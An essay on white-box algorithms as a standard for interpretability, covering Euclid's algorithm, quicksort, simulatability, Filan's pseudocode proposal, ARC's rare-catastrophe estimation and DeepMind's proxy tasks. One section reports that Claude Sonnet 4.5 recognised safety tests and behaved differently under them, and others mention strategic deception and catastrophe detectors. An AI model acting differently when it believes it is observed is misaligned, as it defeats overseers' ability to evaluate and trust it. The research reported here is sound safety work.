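# White-box algorithms: procedures a person can state and run by hand, and their use as a standard for interpretable machine learning

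## What a white-box algorithm is

A white-box algorithm is a procedure that a person can state in ordinary or programming language and then run by hand, within stated limits on length, study time and running time. Long division and the rule for identifying leap years are examples. The term is used mostly in machine learning, where people fit a program to examples instead of writing its rules themselves. Such programs can read handwriting or answer questions fluently, but usually nobody can explain in a few pages how a given one gets from its input to its output. White-box algorithms are useful in themselves, and they also offer a possible standard for what it would mean to understand such a program.

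Stating a procedure means writing it out in full, with every table and constant it needs, so that a stranger who has only the text could carry it out. Running it means working from one input to the output with pencil and paper. The limits on the procedure's length and running time depend on who the person is and what the procedure is for.

No definition of "white-box algorithm" is generally accepted. A programming textbook from the publisher Packt calls an algorithm white-box when its logic is "visible and understandable to a human", which doesn't limit the algorithm's length or require anyone to run it. Software testers call a test white-box when the tester can read the source code. Many writers on machine learning prefer "transparent" or "interpretable", but they don't all mean the same thing by those words either. The definition above is narrower than most, but two people can check whether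 an algorithm meets it. One gives the other the algorithm's text and an input, and both see whether the other person gets the right output by hand.

### Two calculations by hand

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides two given numbers exactly. Its full statement takes four sentences. Divide the larger number by the smaller and note the remainder. If the remainder is zero, the smaller number is the answer. If not, drop the larger number and keep the smaller number and the remainder as the new pair. Then start again. For 252 and 105 the work looks like this:

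- 252 ÷ 105 = 2, remainder 42
- 105 ÷ 42 = 2, remainder 21
- 42 ÷ 21 = 2, remainder 0

The answer is 21, after three divisions. Larger numbers don't require many more. In the opening section of *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard textbook on algorithms, Donald Knuth puts the average number of divisions at roughly 0.84 times the natural logarithm of the first divisor. For a first divisor of a million, that is about a dozen.

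The procedure works because each round leaves the pair's common divisors unchanged. The remainder is the larger number minus a multiple of the smaller, so any number that divides both members of the old pair also divides both members of the new one, and vice versa. A person can run the procedure without knowing this proof, as most people do with long division, and the definition of a white-box algorithm does not require knowing it.

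Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes neural networks as mathematical objects that chain together many simple operations on strings of numbers. For example, a small network that recognises handwritten digits takes an image as 784 brightness values, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 grid. Each of 128 "hidden units" multiplies all 784 values by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. Each of ten output units, one for each digit, then multiplies the 128 results by its own weights and adds up the products. The network outputs the digit with the largest total.

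A neural network's weights start out random, and training changes them without anyone picking their values. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* (2020) describes how the network produces an output for an example, the error goes back through the layers, and each pass adjusts the connections slightly until most of the answers are right.

A person could also run this network by hand. The following estimate is calculated from the layer sizes, not taken from the literature, and assumes ten seconds per multiplication. The network has 784 × 128 = 100,352 connection weights between the image and the hidden units, and 128 × 10 = 1,280 between the hidden units and the outputs. Each of these 101,632 weights requires one multiplication, so the multiplications take 1,016,320 seconds, or about 282 hours, not counting the additions. Someone working eight hours a day would need about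 35 days to classify one image. Blank pixels have a value of zero, so their multiplications can be skipped, but if four fifths of the image is blank, the job still takes about 59 hours.

A person who works through a neural network's calculations for an image by hand learns no rule from doing so. They have correctly calculated that hidden unit 57 is 3.18 and hidden unit 58 is zero, but the calculations don't show what either number represents. The next image will take just as long. By contrast, after running Euclid's algorithm once, most people could do the next pair of numbers from memory.

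An exact statement of this particular network has to include the 101,632 numbers that let it read digits, which fill about 200 pages at 500 numbers to a page. The rule "multiply, add, set negatives to zero, repeat" fits on one line, but it describes every network of the same shape, including one whose weights are still random. *Algorithmic Interpretability*, an online lesson, discusses a similar case, a program that predicts breast cancer risk from genomic data. One can write out the program exactly, coefficients included, like the short formulas that doctors already use, but the result is enormously long. The lesson leaves open whether the program is interpretable. It is not a white-box algorithm, because nobody can study or use the statement in reasonable time, as the definition requires.

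### The person with pencil and paper

People were judging procedures by what a person could do on paper before electronic computers existed. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) set out to define exactly which numbers anyone could calculate by a fixed method. He started from a human clerk doing sums, whom the paper calls a "computer". The clerk writes symbols in squares, as in a child's arithmetic book, can see only a limited number of squares at once, and is always in one of a finite number of "states of mind". Each elementary step changes at most one symbol or moves the clerk's attention a limited distance along the paper. Turing justified these restrictions by ordinary human limits, such as finite memory and the inability to tell a row of fifteen nines from a row of sixteen at a glance.

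Later in the paper, he made this description stricter. He supposed that the clerk leaves after every step, forgets everything, and returns to a note explaining how to do one more step and write the next note. The notes replace the clerk's state of mind. This is a demanding standard for stating a procedure, because everything the clerk needs to carry from one step to the next must be written down.

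Knuth adopted the pencil-and-paper standard in his definition of an algorithm. Among his conditions are that the procedure must end, that every step must be precise, and that every operation must be basic enough to be done "in a finite length of time by someone using pencil and paper". He contrasts algorithms with recipes, where "add a dash of salt" leaves it unclear where the salt should go. Any procedure written in ordinary English can have the same problem. Instructions that are adequate for a trained chef may leave a beginner guessing, so whether a text states a procedure at all can depend on who reads it.

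Neither Turing's test nor Knuth's rules out the digit network. Turing's clerk has unlimited paper and time, and a person can do each of the 101,632 multiplications with a pencil. Turing and Knuth define the right kind of step, and the white-box definition adds the limits. Knuth saw that such limits matter in practice, and remarks that a useful algorithm should take a reasonable number of steps, not merely a finite one. His example is a procedure that would settle whether White can always win at chess, which is finite but will not finish in the lifetime of anyone now alive.

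### Simulatability and the other levels of transparency

Researchers in machine learning arrived at a similar requirement when they tried to say what makes a model interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that papers used the word for several different things, and he separated three levels at which a model can be transparent:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction.
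- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree covers all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the learning procedure. For linear models, for instance, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution.

A white-box algorithm is close to a simulatable model, but with numerical limits in place of "reasonable" time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but suggests that human cognition is limited enough to confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and nearly seventeen hours.

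He also notes that simulatability may divide into two kinds, one based on the size of a model and the other on the work of running it, because the two can grow at very different rates. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path through the tree has 20 questions, the whole tree can contain more than a million, but sorting any one case uses only 20 of them. The chess procedure, by contrast, is small but takes a great deal of work to run.

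| Procedure | Full statement | One run by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Euclid's algorithm | Four sentences | A few divisions |
| Settling chess by exhaustive search | Short | Longer than any lifetime |
| Full decision tree, 20 questions deep | Over a million questions | 20 questions |
| Digit network | 101,632 weights | About 282 hours |

Only Euclid's algorithm meets both conditions. It follows that no family of models is inherently white-box, although linear models and decision trees are commonly labelled "white" and neural networks "black". A neural network with four weights, for example, would be a white-box algorithm. Lipton similarly argues that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

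The definition does not require decomposability, though it is desirable. A person can add up the points on a medical chart without knowing why one symptom is worth three points and another is worth one. Explanations of single parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

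Whether an algorithm is white-box depends on the rule it follows, not on whether the procedure that learned the rule is transparent. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but that millions of weights characterise the network after training. A person can therefore state how a network was produced and still be unable to state what it does. Conversely, a search too long and messy for anyone to follow may find a rule short enough to fit on an index card.

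### Two meanings of "white box"

"White box" can mean that people can see inside a system, or that they understand what is inside. The usual definition of "black box" combines the two senses. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (PHG Foundation, 2020) defines a black-box model as one whose internal workings are unknown to the observer, or known but not interpretable by humans. *Explainability of Algorithms* (Páez, 2025) distinguishes systems that are opaque because they are so complex from those that a company hides for proprietary reasons. A bank's secret ten-line rule for granting loans is a black box to the applicants but a white-box algorithm to the employee who wrote it. If the bank used a large neural network and published all the weights, applicants could read every number, but neither they nor the employee could state the rule.

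Understanding also depends on the person and the time. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes this point from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. For example, Euclid's algorithm is not a white-box algorithm for a child who has not yet learned division.

In 2023 a public argument among AI safety researchers was largely about the two meanings of "white box". One side, which included the head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, called neural networks white boxes because developers have full access to their internals and can analyse and change them with essentially no effort. A critic found this baffling, and wrote that a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, and that specialists spend months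 working out small fragments of one. An engineer given a terabyte of compiled machine code would probably call it a black box, even though every bit is visible. The first side replied that further training can easily reshape a network whether or not anybody understands it, and that this ought to be enough to keep it under control.

The critic's best example was an old thermostat with a metal strip inside and a broken dial. Nobody can adjust it, but anyone can understand it after half a minute of explanation. Conversely, a person can adjust a sealed box with working knobs without understanding how it works. So access, control and understanding are separable, and access and control are poor evidence of understanding.

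Once the meanings of the terms were clear, the two sides disagreed much less about the facts. Both seem to have accepted that programmers can see and retrain the weights, and that explaining why a large language model gave one answer and not another might take decades of work. They still disagreed about how much this matters for safety, and the critic proposed giving up both terms. The EleutherAI researcher also doubted that any complete description of a language model could be intuitive to a person, because the whole is too complex to hold in mind at once. If that is right, people may find white-box algorithms for some of what a language model does, but not for the entire model.

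In "white-box algorithm," "white-box" means that someone understands the procedure well enough to write it down in a text that another person can use.

### The algorithm, its code and a particular run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three ways of understanding a program: knowing which algorithm it carries out, knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened when particular hardware ran the code on particular data. None of these guarantees the others. A mathematician may know Euclid's algorithm thoroughly but be unable to follow a version written for an unfamiliar processor. The person who spent 282 hours on the digit network has a complete record of one run but still does not know the algorithm.

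Someone who can state a white-box algorithm knows the rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs, the kind of knowledge that Creel puts first. Her discussion of climate models shows how a stated algorithm can be wrong. Programmers build these models from many smaller ones, such as models of clouds, ocean currents and ice, and add local patches with no theoretical basis when the pieces do not fit. The full model may still appear to follow a simple algorithm, but the patches may have changed it so that the simple description no longer matches the program being run. A short description of a neural network could fail to match the network in the same way.

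A computer's speed is not an objection to hand-running as a test, because the person does not have to keep up with the machine. Humphreys had described opaque computations as ones too fast for humans to follow. Creel answers that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet people can understand it perfectly well by examining it afterwards.

Her scheme draws on the work of David Marr, a vision scientist who separated the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. People know the digit network's task because they chose it, and they know its machinery because they wrote the code and can print out the weights. But they can't tell from the code or the training examples which algorithm the trained network uses. Some cognitive scientists think we can say we understand neural networks anyway, because each unit does simple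 arithmetic and a thousand units only do more of it. However, while a single unit can compute very little, a large enough collection of units can in principle carry out any algorithm. Two networks might read the same digits equally well, one by comparing whole shapes and the other by picking out strokes. They would then fail on different people's handwriting, so someone who had to rely on one of them would want to know which method it used.

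For large language models, that middle level is still mostly unknown in 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the algorithm from a network's weights and internal activity. It has had some early successes, and Quanta Magazine credits it with helping to explain how language models represent concepts and carry out certain simple tasks. But *Position: We Need an Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI* (2025) calls studies of the algorithms that language models learn and use "sparse", and attributes this to research priorities that favour improving performance through scale.

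## Why such algorithms can serve as a standard for interpretability

Studies of what language models compute can add up only if researchers agree on what would count as understanding one. White-box algorithms suggest an answer, through an argument that starts from a case nobody disputes:

1. People understand some procedures. Quicksort, a common method for putting a list in order, is one of them.
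2. They understand quicksort because they have a short statement of it. With the statement they can run quicksort on any list, and they can also work out how it will behave on lists nobody has tried.
3. A trained neural network is a procedure too, although it comes without such a statement.
4. So people understand a network to the extent that they can put such a statement in its place.

A replacement must be faithful, meaning that it matches the network's outputs and describes how the network produces them. The words "to the extent" allow for partial success. Someone may be able to state what only one component does, or give a description that matches the network's outputs on most inputs but not all.

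This argument is not a proof, because even if people understand quicksort through short statements, there may be other ways to understand a network, and some researchers are pursuing them. A short statement may also give less understanding than the quicksort example suggests.

### What a reader can learn from quicksort

To sort a list with quicksort, take the first item, which programmers call the pivot. Compare every other item with it. Put the smaller ones in a new list on its left and the rest in a new list on its right. Sort both new lists in the same way. A list with one item or none is already in order. For the list 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3 the work looks like this:

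- Pivot 5: 2, 1, 3 go left, and 8, 9 go right (five comparisons)
- Left list, pivot 2: 1 goes left, and 3 goes right (two comparisons)
- Right list, pivot 8: 9 goes right (one comparison)

Reading from left to right gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 9.

A reader can also use the statement to work out facts that hold for every list of numbers. The output must be a rearrangement of the input, because no step adds, drops or changes an item. The procedure must end, because each round sets the pivot aside and leaves fewer items to sort. The result must be in order, because every item to the left of a pivot is smaller than it and every item to the right is at least as large. Test runs could not establish these facts, since even ten different numbers can come in 3,628,800 orders.

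A reader can also work out when quicksort is slow. It saves work by splitting the list, so it saves least when the pivot is the smallest or largest item and one side stays empty. In this version of quicksort, that happens every time if the list is already in order. A list of 1,023 items then takes 1,022 + 1,021 + … + 1 = 522,753 comparisons, against 8,194 if every pivot is the middle value. Someone who had only watched it sort shuffled lists would probably not guess that sorted lists are its worst case. The same reasoning suggests fixing this by picking the pivot at random.

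A reader can work out how an algorithm behaves from its code, but this takes some effort, and not every reader does it. In an online discussion of whether AI systems could be as readable as quicksort, someone who had interviewed many software developers guessed that fewer than 5% of them really understood quicksort, including the cases where it is slow. The researcher who had raised the question replied that most of them had probably never tried. The researcher wrote that anyone can quickly see from the code that the output contains the same items as the input, and that an hour's thought might be enough to find the slow cases.

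### Pseudocode for a neural network

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan proposed a similar standard for neural networks, which he called mechanistic transparency. He wanted tools that produce pseudocode for a trained network, an outline structured like a program but written in terms a person can read. Developers should be able to understand the network from the pseudocode without running it. They could then look for dangerous properties, such as a subroutine for deceiving people, before deploying it.

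The pseudocode may contain large named steps such as "sort", "pick the largest" or "detect cats". Each of these needs its own pseudocode, and so does any large step within it, until every piece is small enough that someone could understand what it does with pen and paper within an hour. In an image classifier, the lowest-level pieces might detect edges. Higher-level pieces would use the edges to find floppy ears, spheres and textures, and the top level would combine those to determine what the picture shows.

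Filan required that replacing every named step with its pseudocode, all the way down, give back the original network or one so close that the differences don't matter. If there are differences, he added, developers should presumably deploy the reconstruction, since that is the network they have explained. The steps must also correspond to real divisions in the computation. One can describe any 256-layer network as "do the first 128 layers, then do the other 128", which is accurate but useless. If a network applies the same small filter all over a picture, the pseudocode should show the repetition.

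The one-hour limit applies to each of the smallest pieces, so it doesn't limit the total time for the whole network. Suppose a network splits into ten parts, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten. At an hour each, the thousand smallest pieces would take one person 25 forty-hour weeks, not counting the time to see how they fit together. A white-box algorithm has to stay within its limits as a whole, so it is a stricter standard than Filan's.

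Another researcher, using chess as an example, asked Filan what such a description offers that an ordinary explanation doesn't. A human player might say she advanced her queen to be more aggressive and will bring up a bishop next. For a simple chess program, the true explanation is that it compared 918,912 moves and countermoves and chose the move with the smallest possible loss. Filan thought the player's answer was better for finding mistakes in her chess. But he thought the program's explanation was less likely to be made up afterwards, applied to every position, and showed more directly how to improve the method, for instance by looking further ahead. He cared that it applied to every position because developers can't simulate every situation their system will meet.

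### Rules that are easy to run and hard to predict

The Collatz rule is even shorter than quicksort. If a number is even, halve it. If it is odd, triple it and add one. Then repeat with the result. Starting from 12, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Computers have confirmed it for all starting numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹, but nobody has proved it. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture*, a newspaper column (Evans, 26 November 2026), still describes it as "easy to state, hard to prove".

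A child can run the Collatz rule, which halves a number if it is even and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232, which a reader would not expect from the rule itself. Nobody has proved whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, so a procedure can be a white-box algorithm even when a basic question about its behavior remains open. If understanding a procedure includes knowing what it will do, a short statement of it isn't enough.

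Knowing the rule is still enough to prove a good deal about it with school algebra. Take any number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and write it as 4*a* + 1. It is odd, so the rule turns it into 12*a* + 4, then 6*a* + 2, then 3*a* + 1. Every such number except 1 therefore drops below its starting value in three steps, which settles infinitely many cases at once. No reasonable standard could require people to know all of a procedure's consequences, since Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every procedure, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

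The Collatz rule shows that the argument should be narrower. With a short statement of a network, its developers would know how it works, but they would still have to work out each property separately, such as whether it ever does some particular harmful thing, as with quicksort's slow lists. This is likely to be harder for systems that act in the world, because what they do next depends on how the world responds. Even a pendulum hanging from another pendulum soon becomes unpredictable, though its equations of motion are short.

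### How much the names contribute

The word "pivot" helps people read quicksort, and in other procedures most of a reader's understanding may come from the names. Wentworth makes this point in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* with a well-known diagram of causes and effects. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The words make the model look clear, but its mathematics doesn't use them. When Wentworth replaces each one with a random string, the model keeps the same content, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's work.

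On this view, interpreting a model means connecting the quantities inside it to things in the world. Writing "tree" next to a node doesn't show that the node responds to trees, and checking whether it does is just as hard as checking what a neuron in a neural network responds to. Wentworth even suggests that the success of neural networks might be lucky, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled number.

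If "pivot" is changed to "x7q" throughout quicksort, a reader can still run the algorithm and prove that its output is a rearrangement of its input. Names matter more for procedures whose inputs describe the world. If a medical chart gives two points for "age over 75", nobody can use it without those words, so a full statement of the procedure has to explain how to determine each input for a patient. Names for intermediate steps are a convenience, and a reader should check that they are accurate.

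Structure is informative even without names. In the scrambled sprinkler diagram, a reader can still see that the top string affects the bottom one only through the string just before it, so changes at the top make no difference if that string stays fixed. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued more broadly that almost any structure that limits how a system thinks is helpful, since it leaves less room for dangerous computations and less to inspect. Discovering that a neural network was running a known inference method over a huge unlabelled diagram would be major progress, and anyone who builds the system that way knows this from the start. The counter-argument was that the benefit comes from the inference method, since a diagram and a network on their own are both just circuits.

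Size also affects interpretability. Another commenter compared two models that do the same job, one with five unlabelled parameters and one with 5,000, and thought the smaller one was obviously easier to interpret. With five parameters, a person can vary each in turn and see what changes. The difference between a trillion parameters and a quadrillion would matter little, because nobody could make sense of either model. This supports limiting a procedure's length, whatever notation it uses.

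Filan's proposal gives some protection against misleading names, because the reader can look up the pseudocode each name stands for. "Detect cats", for example, stands for some arithmetic. Reading that arithmetic won't always reveal whether it detects cats or the sofas they often sit on, so people still need to test it on pictures.

### Programs too big for one reader

Wei Dai, the programmer behind the cryptography library Crypto++, raised a different problem with Filan's idea: pseudocode for a capable network could be perfectly faithful and still be impossible for anyone to read. He pointed out that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand someone else's. He had once completely rewritten a data-compression routine because he could not figure out a bug in it, and his more readable version ran significantly slower. Training a network does not select for readability.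 For a system with human-level abilities, Dai expected so many interacting modules that no team of people could follow them, and he called the likely result "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence". Training for readability at the same time would be much harder, and perhaps impossible, because judging readability takes a lot of resources and improving it reduces performance.

Filan hoped to get around this by finding a fairly simple quantity that makes networks easier to understand and training networks to favour it, so that no person would have to judge every version. He thought few people had tried this. Dai wondered whether the method might work for a few small modules that matter most for safety, if developers trained them separately. Filan feared it wouldn't, because many small modules might be hard to combine into a capable system, and a few large ones would themselves be hard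 to interpret.

A later critic of Filan's programme estimated that human effort made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier understood this way, because researchers had spent years on a single one and were perhaps getting close to understanding its mechanism. Even if that effort grew only in proportion to network size, an understood system would cost about a hundred times as much as an opaque one.

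Researchers working on the problem have since become more pessimistic. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes near-complete reverse-engineering of networks as still far out of reach. One obstacle it lists is self-repair, in which other parts of a network can compensate when experimenters disable one part, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did. Neel Nanda, a founding figure of mechanistic interpretability who works at the company, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

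If nobody can replace a large language model with something readable, that doesn't refute the standard. It means that, by this standard, nobody understands the model, which seems right. But a standard that every system fails doesn't help much in comparing them. For large networks, its value depends on partial successes, such as a component whose whole function someone can state in half a page.

Large conventional programs raise the same issue. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay listed three: the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, Pixar's program that calculates how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. The commenter argued that each may be too complex for any one person to understand, yet all are far more interpretable than a trained network. Nobody could run Unity by hand, but if the standard implies that Unity's makers don't understand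 it, the standard is flawed.

People understand large programs, such as the Unity game engine, in modules. A programmer can read the code that decides whether two objects have collided while relying on a one-line description of the code that draws shadows. Each module, and the outline that puts the modules in order, may be a white-box algorithm even though the whole program is not. For a program this large, the standard has to be that somebody can state and run each part, and that the account of how the parts connect is short enough to follow. A group of people can then understand the program together, though no one member understands all of it.

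This does weaken the standard, and it carries risks. Short descriptions of modules leave things out, and a bug may be in what they omit. Good design also doesn't guarantee that any one person understands the whole system. Engineers build laptops for other engineers to understand, yet the critic who estimated the cost of Filan's programme admitted to not understanding a laptop's mechanism, despite a lot of training in computer science. Filan believed a laptop's developers could understand it that fully, but he wasn't certain. Trained networks are even harder to understand, because nobody chose the boundaries between their parts or described what passes across them. Filan later looked for ways to make networks modular and to find the modules they already have.

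### Explanations that no person reads

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has a standard that doesn't require a person to read the explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with developers who have a detector that classifies each output of a model as catastrophic or not, and who want to know how often the model would set it off. They can run the model on random inputs and count, but if catastrophes are very rare, they will almost never see one.

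Now suppose they learn from the detector's internals that it goes off only when three conditions all hold. They also learn from the model and the range of inputs that the conditions are independent. Each holds for one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or nearly 32,000 years at a million samples per second. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million samples, or three seconds at the same rate.

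A person can follow that explanation, but ARC expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. It plans to write explanations in a formal language and give them to an algorithm that turns them into estimates. ARC would judge an explanation by how good the estimates are, so the explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

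Estimating a network's average output from *k* random samples gives an expected squared error of *V*/*k*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every network architecture, some estimating algorithm matches or beats this error in about the time it takes to run the *k* samples. The algorithm may use an explanation of the particular network, whose length must be at most proportional to the number of weights. It must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that the inputs it has tried are typical of the rest. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, sampling gives an estimated average of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator whose explanation suggests an average of zero would correct its estimate only for those hundred inputs.

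In an early version of this conjecture, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closed this loophole by requiring estimates that are accurate on average across randomly chosen questions about the network. Similarly, quicksort's short statement is valuable because it lets a reader answer questions its author never considered.

In 2025 the group had a method that matched sampling in experiments on networks with random weights, and a sketch of a proof. It had also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. This work is still far from applying to language models.

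If the programme succeeds completely, developers might learn that the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and still have no idea how the network works. That number could be all they need to decide whether to release the network, and a readable statement of how it works wouldn't necessarily have given them the number, as the Collatz rule shows. But the number is much less helpful to someone who wants to repair the network or learn its method.

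People would also have to trust the estimating algorithm, and even software built only to check reasoning can go wrong. Release notes for Lean (2026), a language in which computers check mathematical proofs, describe a July fix for a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement, including a false one, past the core of the checker. A separate checker didn't have that bug but had recently had a different one. So under ARC's approach, people would still need to understand a procedure, but it would be the estimator instead of the network, which should be much easier to understand if the estimator is short.

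### Judging interpretability by its uses

Others prefer to judge interpretability research by what it lets people do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from complete reverse-engineering and now measures its progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future models.

Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the activity, the rate rose to about 8%. This repaired the test, even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what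 was going on inside the model.

Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler components that people may be able to interpret. The team mostly judged these tools by how closely the components added up to the original activity. That measure kept improving, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the result to be meaningful. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers using a few of these components would perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Because of these results, the team now thinks that attempts at full reverse-engineering should also be tested on practical tasks.

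In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose a general criterion of this kind. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They grade it on how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence shows that the action works. They also want researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, such as changing the prompt or training the model further, which often control a language model's behaviour better. They don't expect every project to have immediate uses, and call exploratory work necessary.

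This criterion and the white-box standard can rank the same research very differently. A half-page description of exactly how a small network adds two numbers meets the white-box standard, but it isn't actionable until someone finds a use for it. The work on Sonnet 4.5 is highly actionable, though it didn't enable anyone to state what the model does.

Some critics think that judging by usefulness will fail even by its own standard. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, which broadly supports the change of direction, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the more likely it is to drift away from the real goal. Google DeepMind acknowledges this risk with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that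 the field can't judge understanding and successful intervention separately, because whichever is easier to measure will crowd out the other. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for, especially before they had them. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks that too many already do.

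Usefulness is a good criterion for deciding which research to fund, but it is less convincing as an account of understanding. It is possible to have either control or understanding without the other, as with the thermostat that nobody could adjust, and the researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 had mainly control. People in that position may be unsure what else they have changed. Google DeepMind names this as a central difficulty in such experiments, because researchers have to show that the new behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test and not from a side effect of the intervention.

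Usefulness can also serve as evidence of understanding. Google DeepMind accepts a risky prediction about a model as a proxy task, and Orgad and colleagues describe such a prediction for a language model that sorts lists. Someone who claims to have found the model's sorting algorithm should be able to locate the part that compares two items and interfere with it so that two chosen items swap places in the output. Watching the model sort lists correctly would not show them where to interfere.

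## Limits on length, study time and running time

A standard based on short statements works only if people agree on what counts as short. Otherwise two readers can disagree about whether a three-page procedure is a white-box algorithm and have no way to settle it. The right limits depend on the purpose, but anyone can set them as numbers before looking at a procedure.

### Running a procedure and learning it

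Barnett's 2019 online essay *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* split Lipton's simulatability into two tests. An algorithm has *decision simulatability* if a person can step through it and reach the same output in reasonable time. It has *theory simulatability* if a person can study it for a few hours, give back their study materials, and then run it with a pen and a blank sheet of paper, however long that takes.

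Barnett's example is Monte Carlo tree search, a game-playing method that tries out many possible continuations, partly at random, and favours the moves that have turned out best. Nobody can match a strong version's play by copying its steps in reasonable time, so tree search fails the test of decision simulatability. Yet someone can learn the method in an hour and then work out a move on paper. If the program tries 100,000 continuations for each move and a person needs a minute for each one, a move would take 69 days without a break, but the person would understand what they were doing throughout. Tree search therefore passes the test of theory simulatability. The digit network fails that test because nobody can remember its 101,632 weights after a few hours of study.

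Barnett also thought that a model people can run in reasonable time must be at human level or below. A commenter on the essay replied that training might discover a radically simple way to model the data that nobody had thought of, and that people could then easily step through it. The commenter is right, because a rule that is easy to follow can still be hard to find, and a person who follows it will do better than they did without it.

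Other commenters offered apparent counterexamples to Barnett's test. One pointed out that a large decision tree fails it just as a neural network does, since nobody can remember all the questions and how they connect. Barnett agreed, and said that small trees are interpretable and large ones much less so. The commenter replied that only a large tree would be accurate on a complex task such as classifying images. A tree that large should fail the test, since it isn't a white-box algorithm either.

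A harder case is a person who memorises how to train a network, including the method that generates its random starting weights, then carries out the training on blank paper and uses the result. The network would pass the test even though nobody could say how it works. Barnett replied that the person would also have to memorise the training data, and that even then only the training procedure would be transparent, not the model.

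The reply about data is enough for the digit network. A standard set of training images for this task has 60,000 pictures, or about 47 million brightness values, so the full recipe is over 400 times as long as the list of weights it produces. But someone can train a network to add numbers on examples that a one-line rule generates, and then the full recipe is short. Barnett's test sets no limit on running time, so the objection succeeds against it. A white-box algorithm must also meet a limit on running time, which excludes the recipe. Even for the digit network, calculating the outputs for all 60,000 images once would take more than 1,900 years at ten seconds per multiplication. The limit also excludes tree search, except in versions that try only a few continuations.

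Barnett said he hadn't meant the definition to be precise, and suggested "practically simulatable" as a better name for the idea.

### Adding length and running time together

Another commenter thought that the real difference between tree search and a neural network was how far each can be compressed. The usual measure of this is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. It takes no account of time, so the shortest program might need a million years to finish, which *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) gives as a reason to count running time as well. The commenter eventually settled on a measure called Kt complexity, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin set out in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* in 1984. In the form that Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*,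 uses, it is

Kt(*x*) = min (|*p*| + log₂ *t*)

Here *x* is the output, written as a string of zeros and ones. The minimum runs over all programs *p* that produce *x*, |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits, and *t* is the number of steps *p* takes. The logarithm is rounded up to a whole number.

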